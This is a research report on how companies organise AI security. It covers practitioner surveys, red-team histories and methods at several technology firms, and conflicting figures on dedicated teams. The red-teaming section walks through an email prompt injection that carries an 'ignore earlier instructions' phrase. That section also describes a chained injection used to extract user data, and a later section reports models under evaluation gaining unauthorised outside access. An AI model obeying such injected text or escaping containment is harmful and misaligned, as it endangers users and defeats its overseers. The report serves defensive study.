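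Grosse and colleagues asked which of several protective measures each organisation had in place, including documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations tended to have more of these measures if they had already experienced an incident, expected to become a target or had used models in production for longer. The number of employees did not significantly predict how many measures an organisation had. Respondents who knew about attacks on models also reported more measures, though the survey cannot show whether knowledge led to protection or the other way round.

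### The argument that neglect was reasonable

The studies above tend to treat a missing defence as a failing. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, and it is usually less accurate on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

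They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as honest inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then:

- Ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *pA*
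- Robust model: 1 − *A* + *z*

The robust model makes fewer errors only if *z* is smaller than *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, *z* must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. The extra cost of training further weakens the case for it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledged that an attack may cost far more, for example when a criminal obtains a loan and moves the money abroad. If an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives a break-even loss of *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). With *k* at 10 and the other figures unchanged, the company could accept a loss of about 8.7 percentage points. A company therefore has to estimate how often attacks happen and how much they cost before it can use the argument,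 and most of the practitioners in these studies could not do so.

The authors used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate how realistic different types of attack were. They considered poisoning unrealistic for most companies, but rated evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get the wrong answer, as the most realistic threat. They thought the theft of models or training data was manageable with existing techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds randomness to hide individual records. Attacks that required full knowledge of the model seemed impractical to them in most cases, since anyone with that much access would have easier ways to do harm.

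For many of the remaining risks, they recommended cheaper controls outside the model:

- Sign each item of training data together with its label, so that later changes are detectable.
- Require users to register with a payment card before they can query the model.
- Add fixed business rules that limit what a prediction can trigger.
- Have people check a random sample of the model's predictions, which also gives an estimate of how many inputs are attacks.

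They then examined eight published cases. In one, a badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data, which basic security would have prevented. In another, researchers found strings of text that made the antivirus product Cylance accept malicious files. Home users could install the product, so an attacker could study the detector at leisure, and a robust model was one of the few workable defences.

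The evidence on incidents partly supports this position. Only five of the 139 respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey described an attack on a model, and two of those doubted that it was intentional. Many respondents also had specific reasons for thinking they were safe. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach the training data. But so few teams were looking for attacks that the low number of reports is weak evidence that attacks were rare. One participant in the start-up study had already seen criminals use semi-automated fraud to exploit gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

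The low rating for poisoning is also open to question. One of the five incidents involved a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A digital signature would not have helped, because the labels were wrong before anyone could sign them. Raff and colleagues recognised that a dishonest labeller could get around signing, and noted that giving the same item to several labellers makes this harder. They also excluded entirely manual attacks from their case studies, including the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages. That exclusion suits a paper about automated attacks, but manual attacks also harm companies.

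Their argument is a strong case against buying expensive robust models by default, but a much weaker one for having nobody in charge. Someone has to sign the data, write the business rules, check the sample of predictions, and notice when a model that only staff could use becomes available to the public. A company that had considered an attack and accepted the risk was in a different position from one whose staff had never heard of the attack, even if neither had installed a defence.

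### Language models and agents

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that asked companies using language models or agents the same questions. Two recent interview studies cover related subjects, but neither examines who protects a company's own AI products. *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) reports interviews with early adopters about using language models to write software. Thirteen participants thought the generated code was secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they were not using it in production or for critical applications. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) covers the use of language models in monitoring security alerts, based on interviews with staff who do that work. The interviewers introduced five risks specific to language models because security experts without machine learning expertise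 might not have thought of them.

The closest evidence comes from penetration testers who work on AI agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. This resembles the earlier habit of passing the duty to a supplier or another team, but it is the testers' view and not a survey of developers.

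Neglect is also harder to justify for an agent that can act, such as the benefits chatbot with access to payroll, because a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary wrong answer. The cheaper controls still apply, including fixed rules outside the model.

The penetration testers want researchers to supply ready-made protections that developers can add with a simple call from their code, such as a hardened sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach). Developers would then not need to be experts in prompt injection, but their company would still need somebody to choose the sandbox, decide what the agent may reach from inside it and check that every team uses it.

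## How have large organisations built AI security teams?

Early on, a few technology companies had AI red teams, which attacked the companies' own AI systems, while many others had nobody in charge of protecting theirs. Later cases are more varied. In 2026 the software company GitLab created a product group called AI Security, the bank JPMorganChase advertised jobs in a unit for AI controls, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted other work to improve security.

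Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own papers, blog posts, handbooks and job adverts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviews six red-teaming exercises, most of them at AI companies, and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. A team may therefore have powers that its company has never described in public, such as the power to stop a release.

### The first red teams

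Facebook's AI red team grew out of a contest. In 2018 Cristian Canton, who later led the team, organised a three-day "risk-a-thon" in which staff from across the company competed to trip up its AI systems, according to Wired's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). One group confused the automated hate-speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a way past the pornography filters, but Facebook did not treat the flaw as urgent. In February 2019 Instagram users began to exploit it by laying patterns of dots or grids over banned images. This made more work for human reviewers, and engineers had to retrain the system. Canton told Wired that the contest persuaded him to make this kind of work his "day job".

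The team belonged to a research group, Facebook AI Applied Research, and not to the security function. Facebook AI's staff profile *Joanna Bitton* describes a software engineer with a master's degree in computer science, and its profile *Caner Hazirbas* describes a research scientist with a doctorate. Both list computer vision and adversarial machine learning as research interests. According to RSA Conference's speaker profile *Cristian Canton*, the team studied weaknesses that arise from the use or misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference. Only part of that work is AI security. Altering an image to get past a filter is an attack on a model, but people can spread misinformation without attacking any of Facebook's systems.

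Microsoft's team grew out of the company's existing security red teaming and became an official team in 2018, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. At first it looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that could fool classifiers and similar models. They do not name an incident that prompted the team's creation, but they attribute its later growth to models gaining new abilities, including tool use, and to Microsoft releasing many more AI products.

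Google announced its dedicated AI Red Team in July 2023, a month after publishing its Secure AI Framework, a set of standards for protecting AI systems. The new team joined an established group of professional attackers led by Daniel Fabian, who co-wrote the accompanying report with Crisp. There had been few real attacks to learn from, so Google was preparing for those it expected. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told his colleague Phil Venables that red teaming would play a decisive part in that preparation.

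Google also had more than one such group. In their joint talk *AI red teaming tradecraft*, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues called their arrangement "a team of teams". Fabian led the red teams for security, privacy and machine learning, while Mikel Rodriguez led a combined attack and defence team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. Rodriguez had previously helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense.

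Nvidia had an AI red team by June 2023, when Pearce and Lucas (2023) described it in *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team*. The team was part of information security and consisted of data scientists and offensive security staff, who break into systems with permission. Nvidia did not say when it founded the team or name an event that prompted it. It said it used a red team because standards and mature testing methods for AI did not exist yet, so organisations had to explore the immediate risks for themselves.

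### What Microsoft's team found in 100 products

Microsoft has published the fullest account of what an AI red team does. Between 2021 and October 2024, its team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. These products included standalone models and applications that connected a model to tools, databases or outside information.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm that could follow and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They describe each case in terms of the system, the person whose behaviour the team imitates, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. One of their examples is an assistant that summarises a user's emails:

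1. A scammer sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and display a malicious link.
2. The assistant reads the email and follows the instruction.
3. The user clicks the link, which could steal data or install malicious software.

The team often combines several weaknesses in this way. In one operation, it first used prompt injections in a language rare in the model's training data to find out which internal functions the application could run. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote the injections by hand and did not need the mathematical optimisation that much academic research on adversarial machine learning relies on. Those methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give.

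As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical. The team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks automatically and scores the results. Because a model's answers can vary, the team can also run the same attack many times to estimate how often it works. The team still needs people to choose what to test and to judge specialist answers. For example, it has asked subject experts to assess content that neither its own staff nor a language model could evaluate reliably.

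Some of the flaws had little to do with AI. One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open source video tool. The team uploaded a specially written playlist file that made the server send requests on its behalf and reveal details of internal resources. This well-known type of flaw is called server-side request forgery. The product's developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an environment that could not reach the internal network. A software composition analyser would be a natural way to look for such a flaw.

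The paper also cites outside researchers who worked out the content of encrypted GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot answers from the lengths of the pieces in which the service sent them. The flaw was in the transmission rather than the model, and the remedy was a safer way to send the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a red team should look for ordinary security flaws as well as new ones.

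That conclusion is reasonable, but the paper gives no count of how many operations found each kind of flaw. Only one of its five case studies, the one on the video product, is mainly about a conventional flaw. The other four cover an image that tricked a model into giving dangerous advice, an automated scam, a chatbot's replies to a distressed user, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures. The cases show that conventional flaws can matter in AI products, but not that they are more common or more serious than flaws in the models.

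The last two cases also involve no attacker, so the team's work covers AI safety as well as AI security. The team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content, and separate teams run standard safety benchmarks.

### Combining security and machine learning skills

The FFmpeg flaw and the email example require different knowledge. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a red team needs both kinds, because attackers use the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. It proposes either adding AI experts to a conventional red team or adding security experts to an AI red team.

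Google keeps its AI red team separate from its conventional red team, but the two work together. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) gives the example of an attack that requires access to the systems on which staff build a model. The conventional red team may break into the internal network first, then hand over to the AI specialists once it has the access needed to attack the model. The AI red team also draws on the company's threat intelligence staff, its specialists in abusive content and research from DeepMind.

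Before each exercise, the AI team decides who the imaginary attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It prefers to attack finished products, because an attacker has little to gain from a model alone except the model itself. An assistant that can read business documents or unlock a front door is a more interesting target. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare much of this work to social engineering, in which an attacker persuades a person to do something harmful. They also say that many attacks, including prompt injection, do not require an advanced degree.

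Google limits what the team may do:

- It may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages.
- It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone.
- It may not touch real customer data, so it creates artificial accounts to attack.
- It must keep a detailed log of each exercise.

The log protects the team if someone questions its actions, and defenders can use it to tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides use it to see which steps the defenders missed. At a company that buys access to a model, the rule on ownership would let the red team attack the company's own application, but the team would need the provider's permission to attack anything on the provider's side.

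Nvidia preferred to put security, machine learning and responsible AI skills in the same team or in neighbouring ones. Its general framework suggests that security staff who simulate conventional attacks can look for technical flaws, machine learning researchers can test the model, and responsible AI staff can examine harmful uses. Nvidia reported that its staff learned from each other by working together. Security staff contributed to academic papers, and data scientists found software flaws serious enough to be listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

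Nvidia's team also gave advice on prevention. Developers often save models in Python's "pickle" format, which can run hidden code when somebody opens the file. The team suggested, for example, letting researchers use pickle files during development but blocking them elsewhere and converting models to a safer format before release. It accepted some risk in the research environment as a compromise.

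Its exercises can also reveal gaps in responsibility. In one scenario, an outsider alters models in a storage area that somebody left open to the public. Participants have to say who is responsible for those models and whether that person would notice the change. Participants from a company with the problems described in the earlier interview studies might not be able to answer.

None of the four companies describes its red team as having a veto over releases. Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams receive the resources to fix them. Microsoft repeated this process several times for its Phi-3 language models, and the red team retested them after each round of fixes. Google's team documents its results and shares them with the people concerned. At Nvidia, systems must meet company-wide standards unless management approves an exception.

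A group whose only job is to find flaws may give too little weight to usefulness, which is one reason to leave the final decision to somebody else. Canton told Forbes (*From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers*, 2023) that a model that refuses every request would be "super safe" but useless. But a product manager with a deadline may not take the flaws seriously enough, especially if nobody outside the product team checks the decision.

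### GitLab's AI Security group

GitLab, which sells a platform for writing, testing and releasing software, created an AI security group from scratch in a reorganisation for its fiscal year 2027. *AI Security* (2026), a short page in GitLab's public handbook dated 13 August, describes a group that "secures the AI working environment, from endpoint to model". An endpoint is a device such as a laptop. The group had a technical lead but no engineering manager yet.

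This team's position in the company suggests that it builds security features for customers, although its name and mission could also describe a team that protects GitLab's own AI systems. It belongs to a product division called Security Factory, which, according to GitLab's *Security Factory Stage*, builds tools that find and help fix security problems in customers' code. Neighbouring teams make products such as code scanners and detectors for leaked passwords.

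GitLab has other teams to protect the company itself. GitLab's *Security Capabilities Engineering* assigns security reviews and threat models of new features to the AppSec team, infrastructure to a second team, and flaws in staff devices to a third. It assigns the security features that GitLab sells to the product division. If the new group protected the laptops on which GitLab staff use AI, its work would overlap with that of the team that already looks after those devices.

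The reorganisation also created two related groups, one for AI governance and one for an "AI control plane", a central system for managing AI agents. Both are in a division that, according to GitLab's *Security Governance Stage*, helps customers define security rules and enforce them across the platform.

AI Security is probably mainly a product group, but GitLab has not specified whose working environment it will secure. Mishaev's *Sec FY27 reorg (1/5)*, the handbook change that recorded the reorganisation, describes a third division whose identity and access functions the rest of GitLab depends on, so a product group can also serve the company itself. If AI Security is mainly a product group, it would not count as a dedicated AI security team for GitLab's own systems, although its engineers might need similar skills.

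### JPMorganChase and BBVA

JPMorganChase appears to have an AI security unit within its security organisation. In 2026 the bank advertised for a lead security engineer in "Cybersecurity & Technology Controls for AI/ML". The engineer would attack generative AI and other machine learning systems to find flaws, define the bank's methods for AI red teaming and set up continuous testing. The job also included advising on secure design, monitoring and controls, so it was broader than the work of Microsoft's red team.

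A related JPMorganChase advert from August 2026 listed preferred qualifications that included experience in threat modelling, penetration testing and AI testing tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT. It also listed the basics of cybersecurity, including how systems identify users and control their access. Google and Nvidia had described the same combination of skills.

Other security staff at the bank work on AI as part of a wider job. In Built In Chicago's *JPMorganChase Innovation, Technology & Agility*, an employee who came from the FBI describes leading a global team of security architects. The team supports internal products, customer applications and cloud systems, many of which use AI. The employee says conventional security designs do not always suit these systems.

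Job adverts are weaker evidence than an account of a team's work. They show that the bank had a named unit and wanted to hire for it, but not how many people worked there, whether the bank filled the post or whether the unit could stop a release. The employee's profile comes from a recruitment site, where the bank wants to appeal to applicants.

The Spanish bank BBVA has published more about its arrangements, which look different. It divides its security specialists into offensive teams, defensive teams and teams that support both, but does not present this as a structure specifically for AI. According to *Responsible innovation*, BBVA also keeps an inventory of its AI systems and monitors their accuracy and errors under a data and AI governance strategy. An inventory helps security staff find the systems they need to test, but accuracy checks are unlikely to detect a backdoor. These descriptions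 do not mention a separate AI security team, though BBVA may have AI specialists within its offensive or defensive teams.

A brief search found no comparable account from a company outside technology and banking, so these cases are a poor guide to what manufacturers, retailers or hospitals do.

### Anthropic's temporary reassignment

Anthropic and OpenAI both develop models that can find and exploit security flaws. In the summer of 2026, both companies dealt with incidents in which models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Anthropic had begun its largest move of staff into security work several months earlier.

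In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, gives three reasons. The company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using so many autonomous agents that existing access and monitoring controls were no longer suitable. The company was also adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

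The security work took priority over other projects, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic did not present the 150 engineers as a permanent expansion of its security team or say how many worked on security rather than reliability or privacy.

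Some of the results were conventional security improvements. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model files or customer data. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. A central security team could have specified these changes alone, but the people who ran the affected systems had to help make them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its longer-term goals also require people in different departments to coordinate.

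Anthropic had not extended the same protection to evaluations, particularly those run by outside organisations. In the incidents it reported in July, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third party's test environment, and Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration to keep the models contained. Anthropic concluded that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, but it reached this conclusion before a planned independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

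Anthropic responded by pausing external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and adding a detector that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices, including removing internet access by default, checking the configuration before each evaluation and monitoring the model while it runs. The security work therefore extended to organisations that Anthropic did not manage.

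### OpenAI's requirements for research

OpenAI introduced standards that research projects had to meet before they could run. Immediately after its incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research computing clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each project, or "workload", to decide whether it could restart safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new requirements:

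- Code that a model has written must run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- Network controls must prevent a single break-in from giving unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Staff must reduce permanent access rights and remove shared services that could be vulnerable. OpenAI was also investing in automated tests that attack these boundaries continuously.

The strictest requirements applied to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model and to work involving cyber models. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It confirmed that classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it called for stronger safeguards during development and before release. When OpenAI published the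 new requirements in August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not meet them.

OpenAI says its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

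This is the clearest power to stop work in any of these cases. A red team normally has to persuade a product team that a flaw is serious enough to delay work, whereas at OpenAI the activity is supposed to stop unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. The rule covers training, evaluation and the use of Astra with tools, but it is not a general veto over products. OpenAI has not explained who decides if the three teams disagree. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered, although the figure varied considerably.

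### Forms of organisation and who has authority

These cases suggest several ways to organise AI security work, and a large company may use more than one. The table also includes three arrangements that none of the companies clearly illustrates. Where the companies have not said who decides on a release, the last column describes what usually follows from the reporting line.

| Form | Closest example | What the security staff control | Who decides on a release |
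|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI security team under the CISO | JPMorganChase's AI unit, which appears to be in the security organisation | Standards, advice and testing | The CISO, if company policy allows it; otherwise a business executive |
| AI red team | Microsoft, Google and Nvidia | Attacks and reports, within agreed limits | The product's owner or senior management |
| Security engineers embedded in product teams | No clear permanent example | Daily design and coding decisions in one product | The product manager |
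| Central team with security champions | Anthropic, in part | Central staff set standards and champions apply them | The product manager, unless a central review is compulsory |
| Cross-functional centre of excellence | Google's "team of teams", in part | Shared guidance, methods and expertise | The department that owns the product, or the executive who sponsors the centre |

A central team can set the same rules for every product and assign its specialists where they are most needed. Its authority depends on the CISO's. If the CISO can only recommend changes, the team has little more power over a release than a red team does. It may still help that the team can take a disagreement to an executive outside the product's management.

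Security engineers embedded in a product team know the product well and can influence its design from the start. For example, an engineer on a team building an employee benefits chatbot might persuade the developers to require confirmation before the chatbot changes anyone's bank details. But if the engineer reports to the product manager, the manager can release the chatbot without that protection. Reporting to the CISO would give the engineer more independence, although colleagues might then treat them as an outsider.

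Anthropic's reassignment did the opposite, temporarily moving product engineers into security and related work. The "security buddy" in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle was closer to embedding, but the buddy belonged to the central team and advised the product team rather than joining it.

Security champions keep their main job as developers. The central team usually trains them, gives them standards to apply and helps with difficult cases. Suppose the benefits chatbot's developers also want it to book holidays. Their champion might notice that a hidden instruction in an uploaded document could then change somebody's leave record, and ask the AppSec team to help write a threat model. The champion can raise the problem early because they already join the team's design discussions.

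A similar idea appears in Anthropic's *Security Teams*, a guide for job applicants that carries the company's name but is not on its main website. The application security team provides standards, playbooks and training so that "every engineer can be a security champion". It also reviews designs and runs a programme that pays outside researchers to report flaws. Another team builds secure components that developers can use without becoming security experts. No team in the guide is called "AI security". At a company whose main business is AI, such as Anthropic, much of the ordinary security work already involves protecting models and agents.

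Naming one security champion in each team has advantages over encouraging every engineer to act as one. A named champion can receive extra training and time for the work, and colleagues know whom to ask. If every engineer shares the duty, each may assume that somebody else has done the work. Even a named champion has limited authority, because they usually report to the manager who wants the product released. They need a way to take a serious concern to the central team without that manager's permission.

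Machine learning makes it harder to decide where to place security champions. A champion among a chatbot's software developers may never see how other staff collected and labelled its training data. A company may therefore also need champions in its data and modelling teams, and someone in the central security team who can connect what they all report.

A centre of excellence brings together staff from departments such as security, data science, law and product development. It develops shared methods and helps teams that lack specialist knowledge. Google's "team of teams" also combines groups with different expertise, but Google describes them as red teams. The governance committee that Brian Blakley described also includes several departments, but its main job is to approve or reject projects. A centre that only gives advice cannot stop a release, and its members may have to follow the priorities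 of the departments that employ them.

A company can also make a security review binding without changing who carries it out. A draft change to GitLab's handbook, which the company may not have adopted, would make the review a condition of releasing a finished feature to all customers, with exceptions allowed. A vice president would approve a feature's move from experiment to beta, and the company's executive group would approve the final release. Under such a rule, if an AppSec engineer found a serious flaw, the product manager would have to fix it or ask for an exception, so the engineer would not need to persuade the manager to delay the release.

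## How common are dedicated AI security teams?

Nobody has a reliable count of dedicated AI security teams. A brief search found two surveys of how many companies have one, with results of 10% and 45%. Other surveys on related matters, such as budgets and tools, help show which figure is closer to the truth.

### The surveys

The lower figure comes from SandboxAQ (2025), a survey published by a company that sells security software. In April 2025 the research firm GLG Insights questioned more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and the EU on the company's behalf, all from highly regulated sectors, including finance, healthcare and telecoms. Only 10% of their companies had a dedicated AI security team, and in most organisations existing IT or security teams did the work.

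The higher figure is from Microsoft's white paper *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security*, in which 45% of respondents had a dedicated team and another 35% planned one. The paper dates from November 2024, according to *Accelerate AI adoption with next-gen security and governance capabilities* (LouAdesida, 2024), a product announcement on Microsoft's website, but the responses were collected a few months earlier. The paper's appendix lists two surveys, from June and July 2024, and doesn't specify which one produced the 45%. The June survey is more likely, because the foreword credits the study to the research firm that ran that survey.

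Four other surveys provide indirect evidence:

- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports which department leads AI protection. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.
- Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers ownership, budgets and tools. Pentera sells security testing.
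- Thales' *AI the new insider threat facing organizations* (2026) gives a second figure for budgets. Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* describes the sample.
- IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) lists the AI controls that CISOs have in place. IANS advises security executives and ran the survey with Artico Search.

The table gives Pentera's question word for word. For the other surveys, it gives the sponsor's description of what respondents reported.

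| Survey | Date of answers | Sample | Question or description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June or July 2024 | 402 or 409 IT and security decision-makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees | "dedicated, cross-functional teams" for AI security | 45% have one, 35% plan one |
| SandboxAQ | April 2025 | More than 100 senior security leaders, US and EU | "a dedicated AI security team" | 10% have one |
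| Cloud Security Alliance, for Google | Summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals, organisations of various sizes | Security teams "taking the lead in AI protection" | 53% |
| Pentera | December 2025 | 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees | "Do you have a budget specifically for the cybersecurity of your AI attack surface?" | 1% have a dedicated budget, 21% expect to add one within a year |
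| Thales | Published February 2026 | 3,120 respondents in 20 countries | Dedicated budget for AI security | 30% have one |
| IANS and Artico Search | April to May 2026 | 113 CISOs | AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 16% use it |

Press summaries of such surveys can introduce errors. For example, SecurityBrief's *CISOs warn AI adoption outpaces ability to secure it* (2026) reports that AI was influencing plans to consolidate security tools at 58% of the companies Pentera surveyed. In Pentera's own report, that figure is 85%, and the 58% comes from a different question about insurers.

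### Why one survey found 10% and the other 45%

Chance does not explain the difference. If SandboxAQ had drawn about 100 respondents at random, a result of 10% would fit a true share of roughly 5% to 17%. The same calculation for Microsoft's 402 respondents gives about 40% to 50%. Neither company describes a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the two ranges are far apart.

The surveys' different dates do not explain the gap either. If both had measured the same thing, the share of companies with a team would have fallen by more than three quarters in less than a year, while companies were adopting more AI.

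The wording probably matters most. Microsoft describes the teams as "cross-functional" and advises companies to start building one by forming an AI committee from departments such as security, IT, legal and compliance. A company whose only such group was a governance committee like the one Brian Blakley described could reasonably have told Microsoft that it had a dedicated team.

The team sizes reported in Microsoft's survey also suggest that respondents were counting committees or part-time members. The median was 24 people, although this figure combines existing teams with planned ones. A company with a few thousand employees is unlikely to have hired 24 full-time AI security specialists. It could more easily find 24 people across several departments who spend some of their time on AI security. Microsoft says team size varied with company size but gives no breakdown.

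The two surveys also asked different people. SandboxAQ surveyed senior security leaders, who should know whether they have staff for this work. Microsoft's respondents included IT decision-makers, who might count a project group as an AI security team. Answers can also depend on the respondent's rank. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 senior leaders. Half of the leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but the practitioners disagreed.

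Company size may account for some of the difference. Microsoft surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees, whereas SandboxAQ's announcement does not give a minimum. Larger companies tend to use AI more widely. In Pentera's survey, 31% of companies with 10,000 or more employees had deployed it across the organisation, compared with 12% of those with 3,000 to 4,999. If SandboxAQ's sample included many smaller companies, fewer of its respondents would probably have dedicated teams. Its focus on regulated sectors should have had the opposite effect, since banks and hospitals are under more pressure than most companies to control their systems.

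Microsoft's 45% figure may also leave out companies with no plans to use generative AI, which made up 5% of the respondents who passed the initial screening. If so, and if none of them had a dedicated team, including them would lower the figure only to about 43%.

Both sponsors had something to gain from their results. Microsoft's white paper recommends forming a dedicated team as the first of four steps and adopting a comprehensive security product as the last. The product announcement combined existing and planned teams into one figure of 80%, which might make a customer without a team feel left behind. SandboxAQ used its 10% figure to argue that companies were unprepared, in an announcement that also promoted its product. Nothing suggests that either company altered the answers, but a sponsor can choose how to word the questions and which results to publicise.

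### Which department leads

The Cloud Security Alliance's 53% measures how often the security function leads AI protection, whether or not anyone there specialises in AI. It would include both a bank whose ordinary AppSec engineers review its chatbots and a bank with ten AI security specialists under its CISO. It might exclude a team elsewhere in the company, such as Facebook's early AI red team, which was in a research group. The share of companies with dedicated teams could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

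The answer also depends heavily on the options a survey offers. Pentera let respondents say that several teams shared ownership of AI security, and 56% did. Only 20% said the security team alone owned it. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by the security company Check Point in which 44% named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable, 40% a cross-functional committee and 36% the CIO or IT leadership. These figures add up to 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one.

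The survey for Proofpoint's *2025 State of AI Security*, which covered 275 security and business leaders, found a much smaller role for security leaders. According to Business Wire, CIOs ranked first for AI security ownership, at 29%, and CISOs ranked fourth, at 14.5%. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed only IT and security professionals, who may be more likely to see their own department as leading.

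### Budgets

Pentera's and Thales's findings on budgets differ even more than Microsoft's and SandboxAQ's do on teams. Of Pentera's respondents, 1% had a dedicated budget for AI security and 78% paid for AI security from a broader security category. Thales found that 30% had a dedicated budget, up from 20% a year earlier, while 53% relied on existing security budgets.

Pentera's US-only sample does not explain the gap, because a summary of the US results from Thales (2026) puts the share with a dedicated budget at 17% a year earlier, already far above Pentera's 1%. Company size probably does not explain it either, because Pentera surveyed only companies with at least 3,000 employees, which should have more specialised budgets.

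The results may differ because the surveys counted different things. Pentera's respondents had to choose between a separate budget line for AI security and money within a broader category. The full report from Thales (2026) refers to "new security budgets specifically for AI". A company that had set aside money for one AI security project might fit that description, even if it had no permanent budget line. Check Point's survey found that 52% of organisations were increasing their dedicated AI security budgets, which would be impossible if only 1% had such a budget.

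A dedicated budget is a poor test of whether a company has a team, because a company can pay AI specialists out of its ordinary security budget or create a separate budget only to buy software. Pentera's 1% is therefore compatible with SandboxAQ's 10%.

Many forecasts of higher AI security spending could include AI tools for ordinary defensive work. According to Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*, nearly 90% of CISOs in retail and hospitality expected to spend more on AI-related security, but often by moving money from elsewhere in the budget. KPMG found that nearly 70% of organisations spent more than 11% of their cybersecurity budget on "AI-related initiatives", a phrase that could also cover such tools.

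The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Elusive threats, elastic defense* surveyed 1,000 executives at companies with average annual revenue of about $17 billion. It projects that cybersecurity spending resulting from securing AI will rise by 55% by 2028. IBM produced the research with Palo Alto Networks, and the two companies jointly sell AI security services.

### Staff

In Pentera's survey, 64% of companies expected AI security to increase their spending but not their headcount. Another 21% expected it to increase only their headcount, and 14% expected it to increase both. About 35% therefore expected to add staff because of AI, although the new staff might not be AI specialists.

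The retail and hospitality survey also found that 35% of CISOs planned to hire more full-time security staff, for any reason. Most expected their headcount to stay the same. But 74% of KPMG's respondents expected their cybersecurity teams to grow by more than 11%.

A lack of expertise may hold companies back more than a lack of money. When Pentera asked respondents to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI, half chose a lack of internal expertise and only 17% chose a limited budget. A company without that expertise may buy a product or use a contractor because it cannot find people for a team.

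The IANS survey suggests that many security teams were short of people even for their existing work. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 41% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk said their security team was fully staffed, compared with 9% of pessimists. These figures cover the whole security team, so they do not show how many people worked on AI. But a CISO who cannot fill ordinary posts may find it hard to justify a separate AI security team.

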